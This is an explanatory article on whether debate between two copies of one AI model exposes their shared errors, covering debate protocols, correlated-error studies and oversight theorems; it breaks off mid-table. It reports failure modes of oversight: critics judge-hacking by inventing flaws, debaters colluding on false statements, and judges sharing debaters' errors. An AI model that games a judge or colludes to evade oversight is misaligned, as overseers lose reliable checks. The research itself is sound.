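# Whether debate between two copies of the same AI model exposes the errors both copies share

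## How self-play debate works and what a shared error is

AI debate is a method for supervising an AI system that knows more, or reasons better, than whoever checks its work. Two AI models argue over a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is a form of scalable oversight, the term researchers use for ways of supervising AI that keep working as the AI becomes more capable than its supervisors. Proponents hope that a judge who would never find a mistake alone can recognise it once the opposing model points it out.

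Many versions of debate use self-play, in which the same model argues both sides. The two debaters share one set of weights (the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how a model responds) and differ only in their prompt and role. Irving and colleagues gave as one reason for self-play that it keeps the debaters evenly matched. But if the model has learned something false, both debaters have learned it. A shared error is a mistake that both copies tend to make when each gets the question separately. One view is that opposed rewards will still push each copy to find the other's mistakes. Another is that a flaw neither copy can see stays hidden however hard they argue. Whether debate exposes a shared error depends largely on the rules of the game and the kind of mistake.

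### The debate game

In the original game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss, and each plays only to maximise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska, but a judge who heard only that wouldn't know whether a better place exists. The other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement adds a fact the judge may have overlooked, and the exchange ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's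 mind. The debaters follow the single line of argument they think will decide the question, rather than listing every consideration about Alaska and Bali.

Self-play debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim. A debater lies when it says something it knows is false. A copy that repeats a false belief is not lying in this sense, and its opponent, which shares the belief, may be unable to refute it.

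In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a judge's votes to reward two debaters. One debater, the proposer, gave a solution to a mathematics problem, and the other, the critic, attacked it. They ran the judge eight times on each debate, and each debater's reward was its share of the votes. If six of the eight votes went to the proposer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The two rewards always add up to one, but the game has the same equilibria as it would if they added up to zero. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone.

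Researchers use the game in two different ways. In training, the judge's verdicts serve as rewards for reinforcement learning, which changes the model over many debates. The trained model can then state its answer without a debate. Researchers can also run a single debate with a finished model, and the judge uses the transcript to decide what is true. The two uses have different measures of success. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) care mainly about how often the proposer is right after training, and not necessarily about how often the judge is. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) note that the theory of debate predicts accurate supervision only for debaters whose training has converged. Like many others, they used finished models in their experiments as a stand-in for such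 debaters.

Shared errors are affected differently by reading a single debate and by training on many. A critic that catches a mistake in one run out of fifty is little use to a judge who reads only one debate. In training, that one run can earn a high reward, and the update then makes similar critiques more likely. If the critic never catches the mistake, training has no such critique to reinforce.

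### What two copies share and where they can differ

The copies share the same weights, so they share what the model learned from its training data and the gaps that data left. When the model is trained through debate, both copies also share what it learns from debating. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, roughly half of each training batch came from the model acting as proposer and half from the model acting as critic, and both halves updated the same weights. A skill learned in one role is therefore available in the other, although training in each role may also interfere with learning the other.

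Two copies of one model can still work from different text in a debate. Their prompts may differ slightly or substantially. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave their debaters nearly identical prompts with different answers to defend. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told the proposer to make its solution robust against a hostile reader, and told the critic to look for the single error that would change the final answer. In both experiments, each debater could also reason in private, hidden from the opponent and the judge. The critic therefore reads a finished solution without the reasoning that led to it, and can work through the problem from scratch. Irving and colleagues had suggested the opposite, letting each debater read the other's internal activations so that intentional lies would be trivial to discover.

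A language model usually picks each next word, or piece of a word, at random from a weighted list of options, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the researcher Adam Tauman Kalai. The model answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), then 15 June, then 1 January. All three answers were wrong, although the prompt had asked for an answer only if the model knew it.

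### Sampling slips, recognisable errors and blind spots

Here, a model "believes" an answer if it tends to give and defend that answer when asked on its own. A proposer's mistakes fall into three cases, and exposing the mistake through debate between copies is a very different task in each.

A sampling slip is a mistake in one run that another run of the same model would usually avoid. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and correctly answers 408 in 19 runs out of 20, but drops a carry and answers 308 in the other. If slips are independent, a critic that redoes the multiplication after the proposer slips will get 408 with probability 0.95, and both copies will slip in only about one debate in 400. Both sides of the argument accept that a second copy can help here. But runs can disagree even when the error is not a sampling slip. The three birthdays disagreed, and a fourth run would very likely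 have been wrong too, because the model did not have the fact.

A copy can recognise some shared errors when it checks. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) reports that GPT-4 wrongly said 9677 is not prime and justified this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677, when the product is 9685. Asked separately whether 13 divides 9677, the model correctly said no. It also said 10733 is not prime, factoring it as 3 × 3577, which is 10731. Two copies that both tend to answer "not prime" when asked directly share this error. In a debate, however, the proposer has to defend its answer with a factorisation, and the critic can multiply the two numbers, so the flaw in the explanation is easier to see than the flaw in the answer.

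A blind spot is a shared error that neither copy recognises even when told to look for flaws. A close example is the seahorse emoji, which has never existed, though many people remember one. In an exchange printed in Futurism's *In Its Confusion*, Claude Sonnet 4 said there was a seahorse emoji but produced a unicorn. It said the unicorn was wrong, tried a wave, said that was wrong too, and still maintained that the seahorse was in the standard set. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that GPT-5 made the same error. Claude Sonnet 4 caught each wrong emoji without correcting the false belief behind them. The exchange only illustrates a blind spot, because nobody had told a second copy to attack the claim.

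Whether an error is recognisable or a blind spot depends on the prompt, how long the model reasons, and how training has affected its critical skills. More training can turn a blind spot into an error the model easily catches. Part of the dispute over self-play debate is about how far training can do this.

### The one-honest-server assumption

An older protocol in computer science also has a weak judge and two powerful parties it does not trust. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) considers a client, such as a small laptop, that hires several servers to run a long computation. With two servers, the client accepts the result if both return the same one. If the results differ, the client asks each server for a short cryptographic fingerprint of its computation's state at the halfway point, which the server cannot later change. If the fingerprints match,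 the servers first diverged in the second half, and if not, in the first half. The client keeps halving the disputed stretch until it reaches a single step where the servers agree on the starting point but not on the outcome. It then carries out that step itself to see which server was wrong.

Because each round halves the range in dispute, a dispute over a million steps takes only about twenty rounds (2 to the power 20 is just over a million). Irving and colleagues use the same method in debate. If a debater claims to know how many primes lie below some huge number, it must also state the count for the lower half of the range. The opponent says which half contains the false count, and they repeat the process on that half until the judge only has to check whether one number is prime.

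Refereed delegation guarantees a correct result only if at least one server is honest, which here means that it ran the computation correctly, not just that it meant to. If both servers return the same wrong result, no dispute begins, so the client checks none of the steps and accepts the error.

A practical counterpart exists in blockchains. *Specular* (Ye, Misra and colleagues, 2022) discusses optimistic rollups, which move transactions to a faster outside network and settle disputes with this same kind of game. Their security depends on at least one of many participants being honest. But the designs the paper criticises in effect require every participant to run the same authorised program, so a bug in it leads all of them, however many there are, to the same invalid result. The paper warns that such a result can go undisputed and cost users their money.

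Rewards can replace part of the honesty assumption. *Refereed Learning* (2025) mentions a commercial application in which the servers are competing, self-interested parties and a refereed delegation protocol gives them a reason to be truthful. This incentive deters cheating by a server that could compute the right answer, but it doesn't help when a server's program has a fault its owner doesn't know about. How much rewards can help in self-play debate therefore depends on how much of the copies' shared error resembles cheating rather than an unknown fault.

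### What each form of debate does with a shared false belief

Two copies of an AI model may both believe something false, such as that a seahorse emoji exists, when the judge doesn't know the answer. Some forms of debate require the copies to argue opposite sides anyway, while others let them agree.

If the debaters choose their answers freely, as in the 2018 game, both will say that the emoji exists. Irving and colleagues saw this freedom as a virtue, since it means that no debater has to lie. A copy would still gain by answering "no" if it expected to win the argument, but a copy that believes the emoji exists and trusts the judge to end up at the truth has no reason to expect that. So the judge hears the same false answer twice and may well become more confident in it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied a similar form, in which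 a critic sees the proposer's answer and decides whether to agree. Both debaters can win or both can lose, so a critic that shares the proposer's error has every reason to endorse it.

When sides are assigned, the copies don't choose which answer to defend. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used multiple-choice questions about short stories and assigned one copy the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Khan and colleagues had set up their debates in much the same way. If both copies believe there is a seahorse emoji, one of them still has to argue that there isn't. The correct answer therefore has an advocate, though perhaps a weak one, as long as it is among the options. A yes-or-no question always includes it, and in the experiments a dataset supplied it. On an open question, where the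 model generates the options, a shared error can keep the right answer from ever coming up.

In open debate, a format Kenton and colleagues tested in 2024, one debater defends the answer the model gives when asked directly, and the other defends the opposite answer. The model's direct answer was right on 88% of questions with a source text, 84% of text questions without one and 71% of questions with images. When it was wrong, the second debater was defending the correct answer against the model's own. It is unclear how many of these wrong answers were shared errors and how many were sampling slips, because a single direct answer isn't enough to tell them apart.

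In the proposer-and-critic form, a dispute begins even when the question is open, because the critic earns its reward when the judge rejects the proposer's answer, whatever the critic itself believes. For cases where the critic saw no mistake, one prompt used by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues told it not to call the solution correct, since it might have missed something, and to direct the judge to the part most in need of attention. Another prompt asked for an "honest broker" who would confirm correct solutions. The critic given this prompt often conceded early in training but rarely did so later.

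So the critic will always object, but not necessarily to the actual flaw. If both copies wrongly treat a seahorse emoji as real, the critic might argue over what counts as an emoji, which wouldn't expose the error. Or it might ask for the emoji's code point, the number that the Unicode standard assigns to each character. It could ask this without doubting that the emoji exists. The proposer has no correct number to give, and a judge who looks up a false one will discover that it is wrong.

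### The steps to exposure

For a debate to expose an error, three things have to happen in turn. The critic has to notice the flaw, it has to state the flaw convincingly, and the judge has to accept the point. The chance of exposure is then a product:

P(exposure) = P(critic notices) × P(critic states it well, given that it noticed) × P(judge accepts, given a good statement)

With made-up probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, debate exposes the error only about 29% of the time, even though each step is more likely than not to succeed. For a blind spot, the first probability is close to zero, so a more eloquent critic or a more careful judge hardly changes the result. The two ways around this, described earlier, are to assign one copy to argue for the correct answer, so that it doesn't have to discover the error itself, or to have the critic point to a weak place and leave the judge to find the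 flaw there.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested noticing errors separately from convincing the judge. They fixed the proposer's solutions and trained only the critic, using the known correct answers. The critic learned to label solutions right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so. It improved slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the true verdict, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or because the judge tended to keep its initial verdict. The model could evidently learn to tell good solutions from bad ones on these problems, but it learned this from an answer key, which a real debate would not have. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the debate reward alone would bring out the same ability.

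A flaw can also be hard to explain. The same researchers capped critiques at between 50 and 150 words because, without a cap, the critic won almost every debate simply by writing more. They acknowledge that this may be too short to explain a subtle error.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to treat the objection as testimony to summarise. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings is a small sample. Both conditions were also missing in the same two pairings, so the data cannot show which matters more.

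A wrong answer can also lose the debate without its error being exposed. In the 2026 experiment, the judge ruled on the proposer's final answer, not on the reasoning, so a critic that invented a flaw in a wrong solution could earn the same reward as one that found the real flaw. The proposer's reward would still fall, as it should. But an invented flaw works just as well against a correct solution, and a critic that wins this way is judge hacking, which means exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of being right.

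## Measurements of how often models fail on the same questions

The simplest way for a critic to notice a mistake is to work out its own answer and compare. This works only if the critic gets the question right when the proposer got it wrong. The overall error rate doesn't show how often that happens, because a model that is wrong on 20% of questions may miss different questions on each attempt, due to random sampling, or the same ones every time.

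### The joint failure rate of two runs

Let θ(x) be the probability that one run of a model gets question x wrong. The average of θ over all questions is the ordinary error rate, p. If two runs on the same question are independent of each other, both get it wrong with probability θ(x)². Averaging this over the questions gives the joint failure rate:

P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average over questions, and Var(θ) is the variance of θ, which measures how much the chance of failure differs between questions. The second step rearranges the definition of variance, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − p². Multiplying the two error rates gives p², which underestimates how often both fail on the same question unless every question is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee developed this model for separately written versions of a program.

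Suppose a model fails 5% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 80% of the time on the rest.

| Questions | Share | θ | Share × θ | Share × θ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Harder | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.128 |
| All | 1.00 | | p = 0.20 | joint failure = 0.13 |

Each of the two runs fails on 20% of questions, and both fail on 13%, over three times the 4% expected if their failures were independent. When one run is wrong, the other is also wrong 65% of the time (0.13/0.20) and right only 35% of the time. If failures were independent, it would be right 80% of the time. The failures on the easier questions are random sampling errors, but four out of five wrong answers come from the harder questions, where the runs share the error.

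In the example, the proposer's run is wrong and the critic's is right on 7% of questions, and the reverse is true on another 7%. When exactly one run is wrong, it is equally likely to be either. The judge therefore has to rely on the arguments to choose between the answers, because the disagreement alone gives no reason to prefer one.

Dividing Var(θ) by p(1 − p) gives the error correlation between two runs, which measures how much more often they fail together than they would if their failures were independent. In the example it is 0.09/0.16, or about 0.56. The correlation is 0 when all questions are equally hard and 1 when the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, in which case solving the question again never helps.

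### A precedent in software

In N-version programming, which predates language models, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the finished versions vote on each output. Engineers hoped the versions would fail independently, so that the others would outvote a bug in any one. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested whether they do. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, who did not communicate, each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. Different programmers had found the same parts of the task hard, and later work traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of fault, chiefly in particular geometric calculations.

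Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Forty-eight programs, written in three languages by agents running models from several companies, passed an entry test of 200 cases. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Correlated failures make a second opinion less useful, but voting still greatly reduced the number of failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three voting together failed 131 times on average. About two-thirds of all possible groups of three never failed.

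### Repeated samples from one model

The formula assumes that two runs have nothing in common beyond the question and the model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They gave 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate, to 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and collected about 350 answers per problem from each model. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of one. After they subtracted the average error for each problem and batch, the remaining errors of two runs were almost uncorrelated (correlations between −0.01 and +0.03), so runs on the same problem behaved like independent draws.

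That independence was of little use, because the average errors themselves were large and varied a lot from problem to problem. Across the whole set, the errors of two runs of the same model correlated at 0.906, compared with 0.591 for runs of two different models. A standard formula converts such a correlation r into the number of independent answers that N runs are worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

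With r = 0.906, thirty runs are equivalent to 1.1 independent answers, and two runs to 1.05. In the experiment, averaging thirty answers reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74–79% if the runs had been unbiased on each problem. When the agents read each other's answers and revised their own over three rounds, the spread of the answers fell by 93%, but the average error on each problem was essentially unchanged. However, no agent had an incentive to prove another wrong. Fermi problems are also an extreme case, since an estimate gives a critic less to check than a calculation or a proof. The models were also small, and their extended reasoning modes were switched off.

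In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on factual questions about science and trivia. Whenever a model gave a wrong answer, they randomly sampled 15 more answers from it and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. If this pattern holds for current models, better models make fewer mistakes that a second run would catch, and a larger share of their mistakes are ones it would repeat. The test would count many shared errors as inconsistent, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time would give it 15 times in a row only about 3.5% of the time.

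Two runs of the same model can both be wrong and still disagree. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated coding tasks into formal specifications, and a solver checked whether two specifications meant the same thing. Among pairs of wrong specifications from one model, about 25% had the same wrong meaning on one set of tasks and about 10% on another. In most of these joint failures, two copies would have different answers to debate, although neither would be defending the right one.

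Two copies in a debate also share more than two fresh samples do, because both read the same exchange. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that a single model tends to get right or wrong together. There were none among independently drawn answers, but they appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Shared context can therefore make errors coincide even when they would not in separate runs.

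### Models from different developers

Even models trained by different companies, which share no weights, often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture or a similar size, agreed more on their errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

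Random choice is a weak baseline for shared errors, because almost everyone finds some wrong options tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter one. They ran 38 models five times each on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other models' answers to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide. On their scale, 0 means no more shared errors than this baseline predicts and 1 is the maximum. Pairs whose free-form writing had the most structure in common averaged 0.167, and pairs with the least averaged 0.086. Even the least similar models shared more errors than the baseline predicts, but the excess was much smaller than in the raw figures.

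Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for accuracy with a measure they call CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option when each samples its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is what unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so chance agreement is 0.653. If they actually agree on 85%, CAPA is (0.85 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.57. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would. Even two copies of one model score below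 1 if the model is unsure between options, because the copies may then choose differently.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers don't think difficulty explains the trend. Kim and colleagues found a similar trend in a separate dataset, but both analyses used multiple-choice questions and models well over a year older than those in use at the end of 2026.

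Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This looks more hopeful than the result from Kim and colleagues, who counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues also counted questions that the second model got right or answered inconsistently. Two models can therefore give the same wrong answer to most of the questions they both get wrong, while one still avoids many of the other's errors. This matters for debate between different models, one of the proposed remedies.

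The judge in a debate can also share the debaters' errors. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 other models without an answer key. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. In a debate, a judge from the same family as the debaters may already accept the answer that the critic has to refute.

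### Hard questions or common flaws

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether models fail together simply because some questions are hard for anyone. He gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items that ask whether one sentence follows from another, each labelled by 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so by the formula above the nine models are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 22 percentage points less often than that of a panel of independent voters would have been. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human labellers disagreed, and it explained only about 7% of this gap, or 13.5% when he sorted the items more finely.

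Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a much larger collection of model answers. The median CAPA between models was 0.498. After he adjusted for each question's difficulty, estimated from the models' right and wrong answers, the median remaining correlation was −0.018. Almost all the joint failure was consistent with some questions being hard for most models. Zinner published the work on his own website and did not release enough material to repeat the full analysis, so his result deserves less weight than Kohli's.

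The two results may be compatible. A question can be hard for models without being hard for people, and Kohli's measure would miss that kind of difficulty while Zinner's would include it. The distinction does not affect the joint failure rate, which rises with any variation in θ, whatever the cause. It does matter for debate, because if people find a question easy, a human judge may see the flaw as soon as the critic points near it, or even without the critic.

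Giving models from the same family different prompts seems to do little to make their errors differ. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on 21 judge configurations, spanning several prompts and model families, that checked product data. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, and a new prompt added much less to the panel than a new family did. This is discouraging for debate between copies of the same model, but these judges all had the same task, and none of the prompts set one judge against another.

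### Looking for flaws

Peer review is closer to what a critic does, because reviewers have to find weaknesses in finished work. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (2026), Mueller and colleagues had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did. But the eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers. Their pooled reviews missed 33–47% of the weaknesses human reviewers raised, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors.

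The models changed their views together through the authors' rebuttal, the reviewers' discussion and the final decision, and their shared errors persisted. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that after models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. In a separate test, nine AI decision-makers all disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews.

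Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more diverse models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None restored independent judgement while also improving the panel's scores. The researchers measured every result against the opinions of human reviewers, who can also be wrong. In the main count of missed weaknesses, the models got no credit for problems that only they raised. The models also worked as a committee, and none was rewarded for showing that another was mistaken.

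AI reviewers look more varied when the flaws are known in advance. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes six reviewer systems searching astrophysics papers for planted errors. The correlation between the sets of errors that two systems caught ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, so a second system often caught errors that the first had missed, even when their success rates were similar. But the systems had not written these papers, and a model may be better at spotting an error that someone else planted than one it would have made itself.

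Nearly all the measurements in this section are limited evidence about self-play debate, because they show how often two models, or two runs of one model, give the same wrong answer, not that a copy told to attack that answer would miss the flaw. GPT-4, for instance, gave a false divisor for 9677 but rejected it when asked about it separately. The 35% in the worked example is the success rate of a critic that only solves the question again. A critic may do better if it checks the proposer's steps, or worse if it finds the proposer's argument persuasive.

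Tan and colleagues tested whether models could recognise their own repeated mistakes. They showed four models their own answers and asked each model how likely the answer was to be true. The score was the probability that a model would rate a correct answer above a wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.85 for inconsistent errors and from 0.53 to 0.75 for self-consistent errors. The models were therefore worse at recognising the mistakes that a second copy would repeat, though usually better than chance. However, the models gave only a quick verdict, and they were not told to look for the weakest step or rewarded for finding it.

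## The argument that opposed roles bring shared errors to light

Self-play debate rewards the critic for showing that the other copy is wrong, so the critic has an incentive to look for faults even in an answer it would have given itself. Almost none of the models in these measurements had that incentive. Supporters of debate hope that, with enough training, the incentive makes up for the two copies starting with the same beliefs.

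### The case made in 2018

Irving and colleagues hoped that, if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, both debaters at equilibrium would tell the truth as convincingly as they could, and each would look for details and counterarguments the other had missed. They also hoped that self-play training would then find something close to this equilibrium, as it had found strong play in Go and chess.

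A critic much weaker than the proposer may be unable to refute its lies. Two copies of one model share the same weights and are equally capable, so the critic should be able to follow any argument the proposer can construct. Speaking first or last may still give one side an advantage, but researchers can measure that by running the debate twice with the order swapped. However, the copies also have the same knowledge, and equal ability doesn't help a critic that believes the proposer's false statement.

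Irving and colleagues propose letting each debater read the other's activations (the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text), but this has a similar limit. A critic might see from them that the proposer is asserting something it represents as false, though the critic would still have to convince the judge. If both copies believe a false statement, the proposer represents it as true, so its activations give the critic no sign of the error.

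Their point about rising difficulty is more promising for exposing shared errors. Both debaters are weak at the start of training, so the critic only has to beat a weak proposer. As the proposer stops making easy mistakes, the critic can do better only by finding subtler ones, and a better critic in turn forces the proposer to improve. A mistake that both copies share may survive the early stages, but exposing it eventually becomes one of the few ways left for the critic to win.

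Debaters have this incentive to expose each other's errors only while their rewards conflict. Irving and colleagues rejected the idea of rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, although it sounds safer than training models to be convincing. They reasoned that nobody can define honesty in advance, so the two could collude on false but mutually consistent statements.

They also worried that the critic might lose its skills. In the cycle they describe, both debaters learn to point out flaws as they learn to be honest, then forget how once there are no lies left to attack. One debater then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of opponents from earlier stages sometimes prevents this. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used such a pool, and later versions worked without one. The same forgetting could leave a shared error unchallenged. If the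 proposer is right on 999 questions out of 1,000, attacks on its answers almost never succeed, and the critic may be out of practice when the one wrong answer comes up.

Debate may also fail on questions that neither debater can answer. Irving and colleagues wanted the judge to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. Debates become obviously useless if debaters admit ignorance too often, but an observer may not notice if they admit it too rarely, because the only sign would be a critic winning by pointing it out. The model that invented three birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai shows the problem. A critic that would have invented a date itself would struggle to argue that no date is justified, although it could sample a second date and show the judge that the two disagree.

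### What the theorems guarantee

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealised debate in which a computer program replaces the human judge. The program has to be fast: its running time may grow only as a fixed power of the length of the question, which computer scientists call polynomial time. In a debate with one statement from each side, the proposer's answer to a question q stands if

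there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge accepts (q, x, y).

Each further pair of turns adds another "there is" and another "for every". If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, optimal debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class almost certainly contains far more problems than a fast judge could solve alone.

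The critic's job is to test whether the answer holds up against every reply. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic finds a winning reply whenever one exists. A real critic tries only the replies that occur to it. If the winning reply occurs to neither copy, the judge accepts a false answer. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the critic did not play optimally.

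Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, asked what is possible when the honest debater has only polynomial time. Their protocols have to meet two conditions:

- If the proposer's answer is right, an honest proposer wins with probability at least c against every possible critic.
- If the answer is wrong, an honest critic keeps the proposer's chance of winning to at most s, whatever the proposer does.

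Here c is above one half and s is below it, so the honest side wins more often than not, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

In one of their protocols, the proposer writes out every step of a computation, the critic names a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of T steps, each honest debater does work on the order of T log T, but the number of human judgements does not grow with T. A person might therefore have to judge only one step of a million-step computation.

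To find the wrong step, the honest critic runs the whole computation itself and compares its version with the proposer's. If a blind spot leads the critic to make the same mistake at the same step, the versions match, the critic has nothing to report, and the guarantee fails. An honest debater therefore has to be correct as well as sincere, as do the servers in refereed delegation.

Some of the protocols use cross-examination, in which one party questions a fresh copy of a debater that has not seen the rest of the debate. This makes lying difficult because independent copies have to give the same account, but copies that share a false belief do so without coordinating.

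The computation may also include steps that depend on human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose the proposer estimates that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in a certain study, and leaves the study out. If the critic objects, raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters. But if only a quarter of raters would find one and both copies estimate three-quarters, the critic has no reason to object, so nobody asks the raters and the study stays out.

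Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may assume debaters know human judgement more accurately than they do. Their proof requires honest estimates to be within 1/(1200K) of the true share, where K measures how strongly the final result depends on small changes in human judgement. With K = 1, that is less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the estimate in the caffeine example is off by fifty percentage points. A sharper proof might allow larger errors, but hardly errors of that size. The rule for using the finished models also leaves little room for error, because no human takes part at that stage and the user trusts the proposer's output as long as the critic raises no objection.

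Other formal work also starts with debaters that know the truth. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a model in which both debaters see the true state of the world before they choose their answers, and it mentions debaters with imperfect information only as a possible extension. The small experiment in the 2018 paper had a similar design. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, and the researchers assigned the correct digit to one debater. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. The truth can therefore win when one debater already has it, but the experiment did not test whether a debater would discover it.

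More recent protocols reduce the computing power an honest debater needs or strengthen its incentive to be honest. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) dealt with obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw the honest debater would need far too much computing to find. They showed that an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent if the problem is stable enough. For the same class of problems, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning a debater's best choice whatever the opponent does.

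These theorems show that a winning honest strategy exists within stated limits on computing, but training still has to find it. Unlike refereed delegation, which requires one server to be honest from the start, they do not require this of either debater.

### A shared mistake about the number 91

The prime-counting debate from the 2018 paper shows how training could correct a mistake that both copies make. Suppose both copies think that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. They are right about every other number, so each counts 26 primes up to 100 when there are only 25. The proposer answers 26, and the critic keeps choosing which half to dispute, as described earlier, until a single number is left for the judge to test by division. If the critic happens to steer towards 91, the debate goes like this:

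| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | Lower part | Upper part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 1–50: 15 | 51–100: 11 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 51–75: 6 | 76–100: 5 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 76–88: 2 | 89–100: 3 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 89–94: 2 | 95–100: 1 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 89–91: 2 | 92–94: 0 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 89–90: 1 | 91: 1 |

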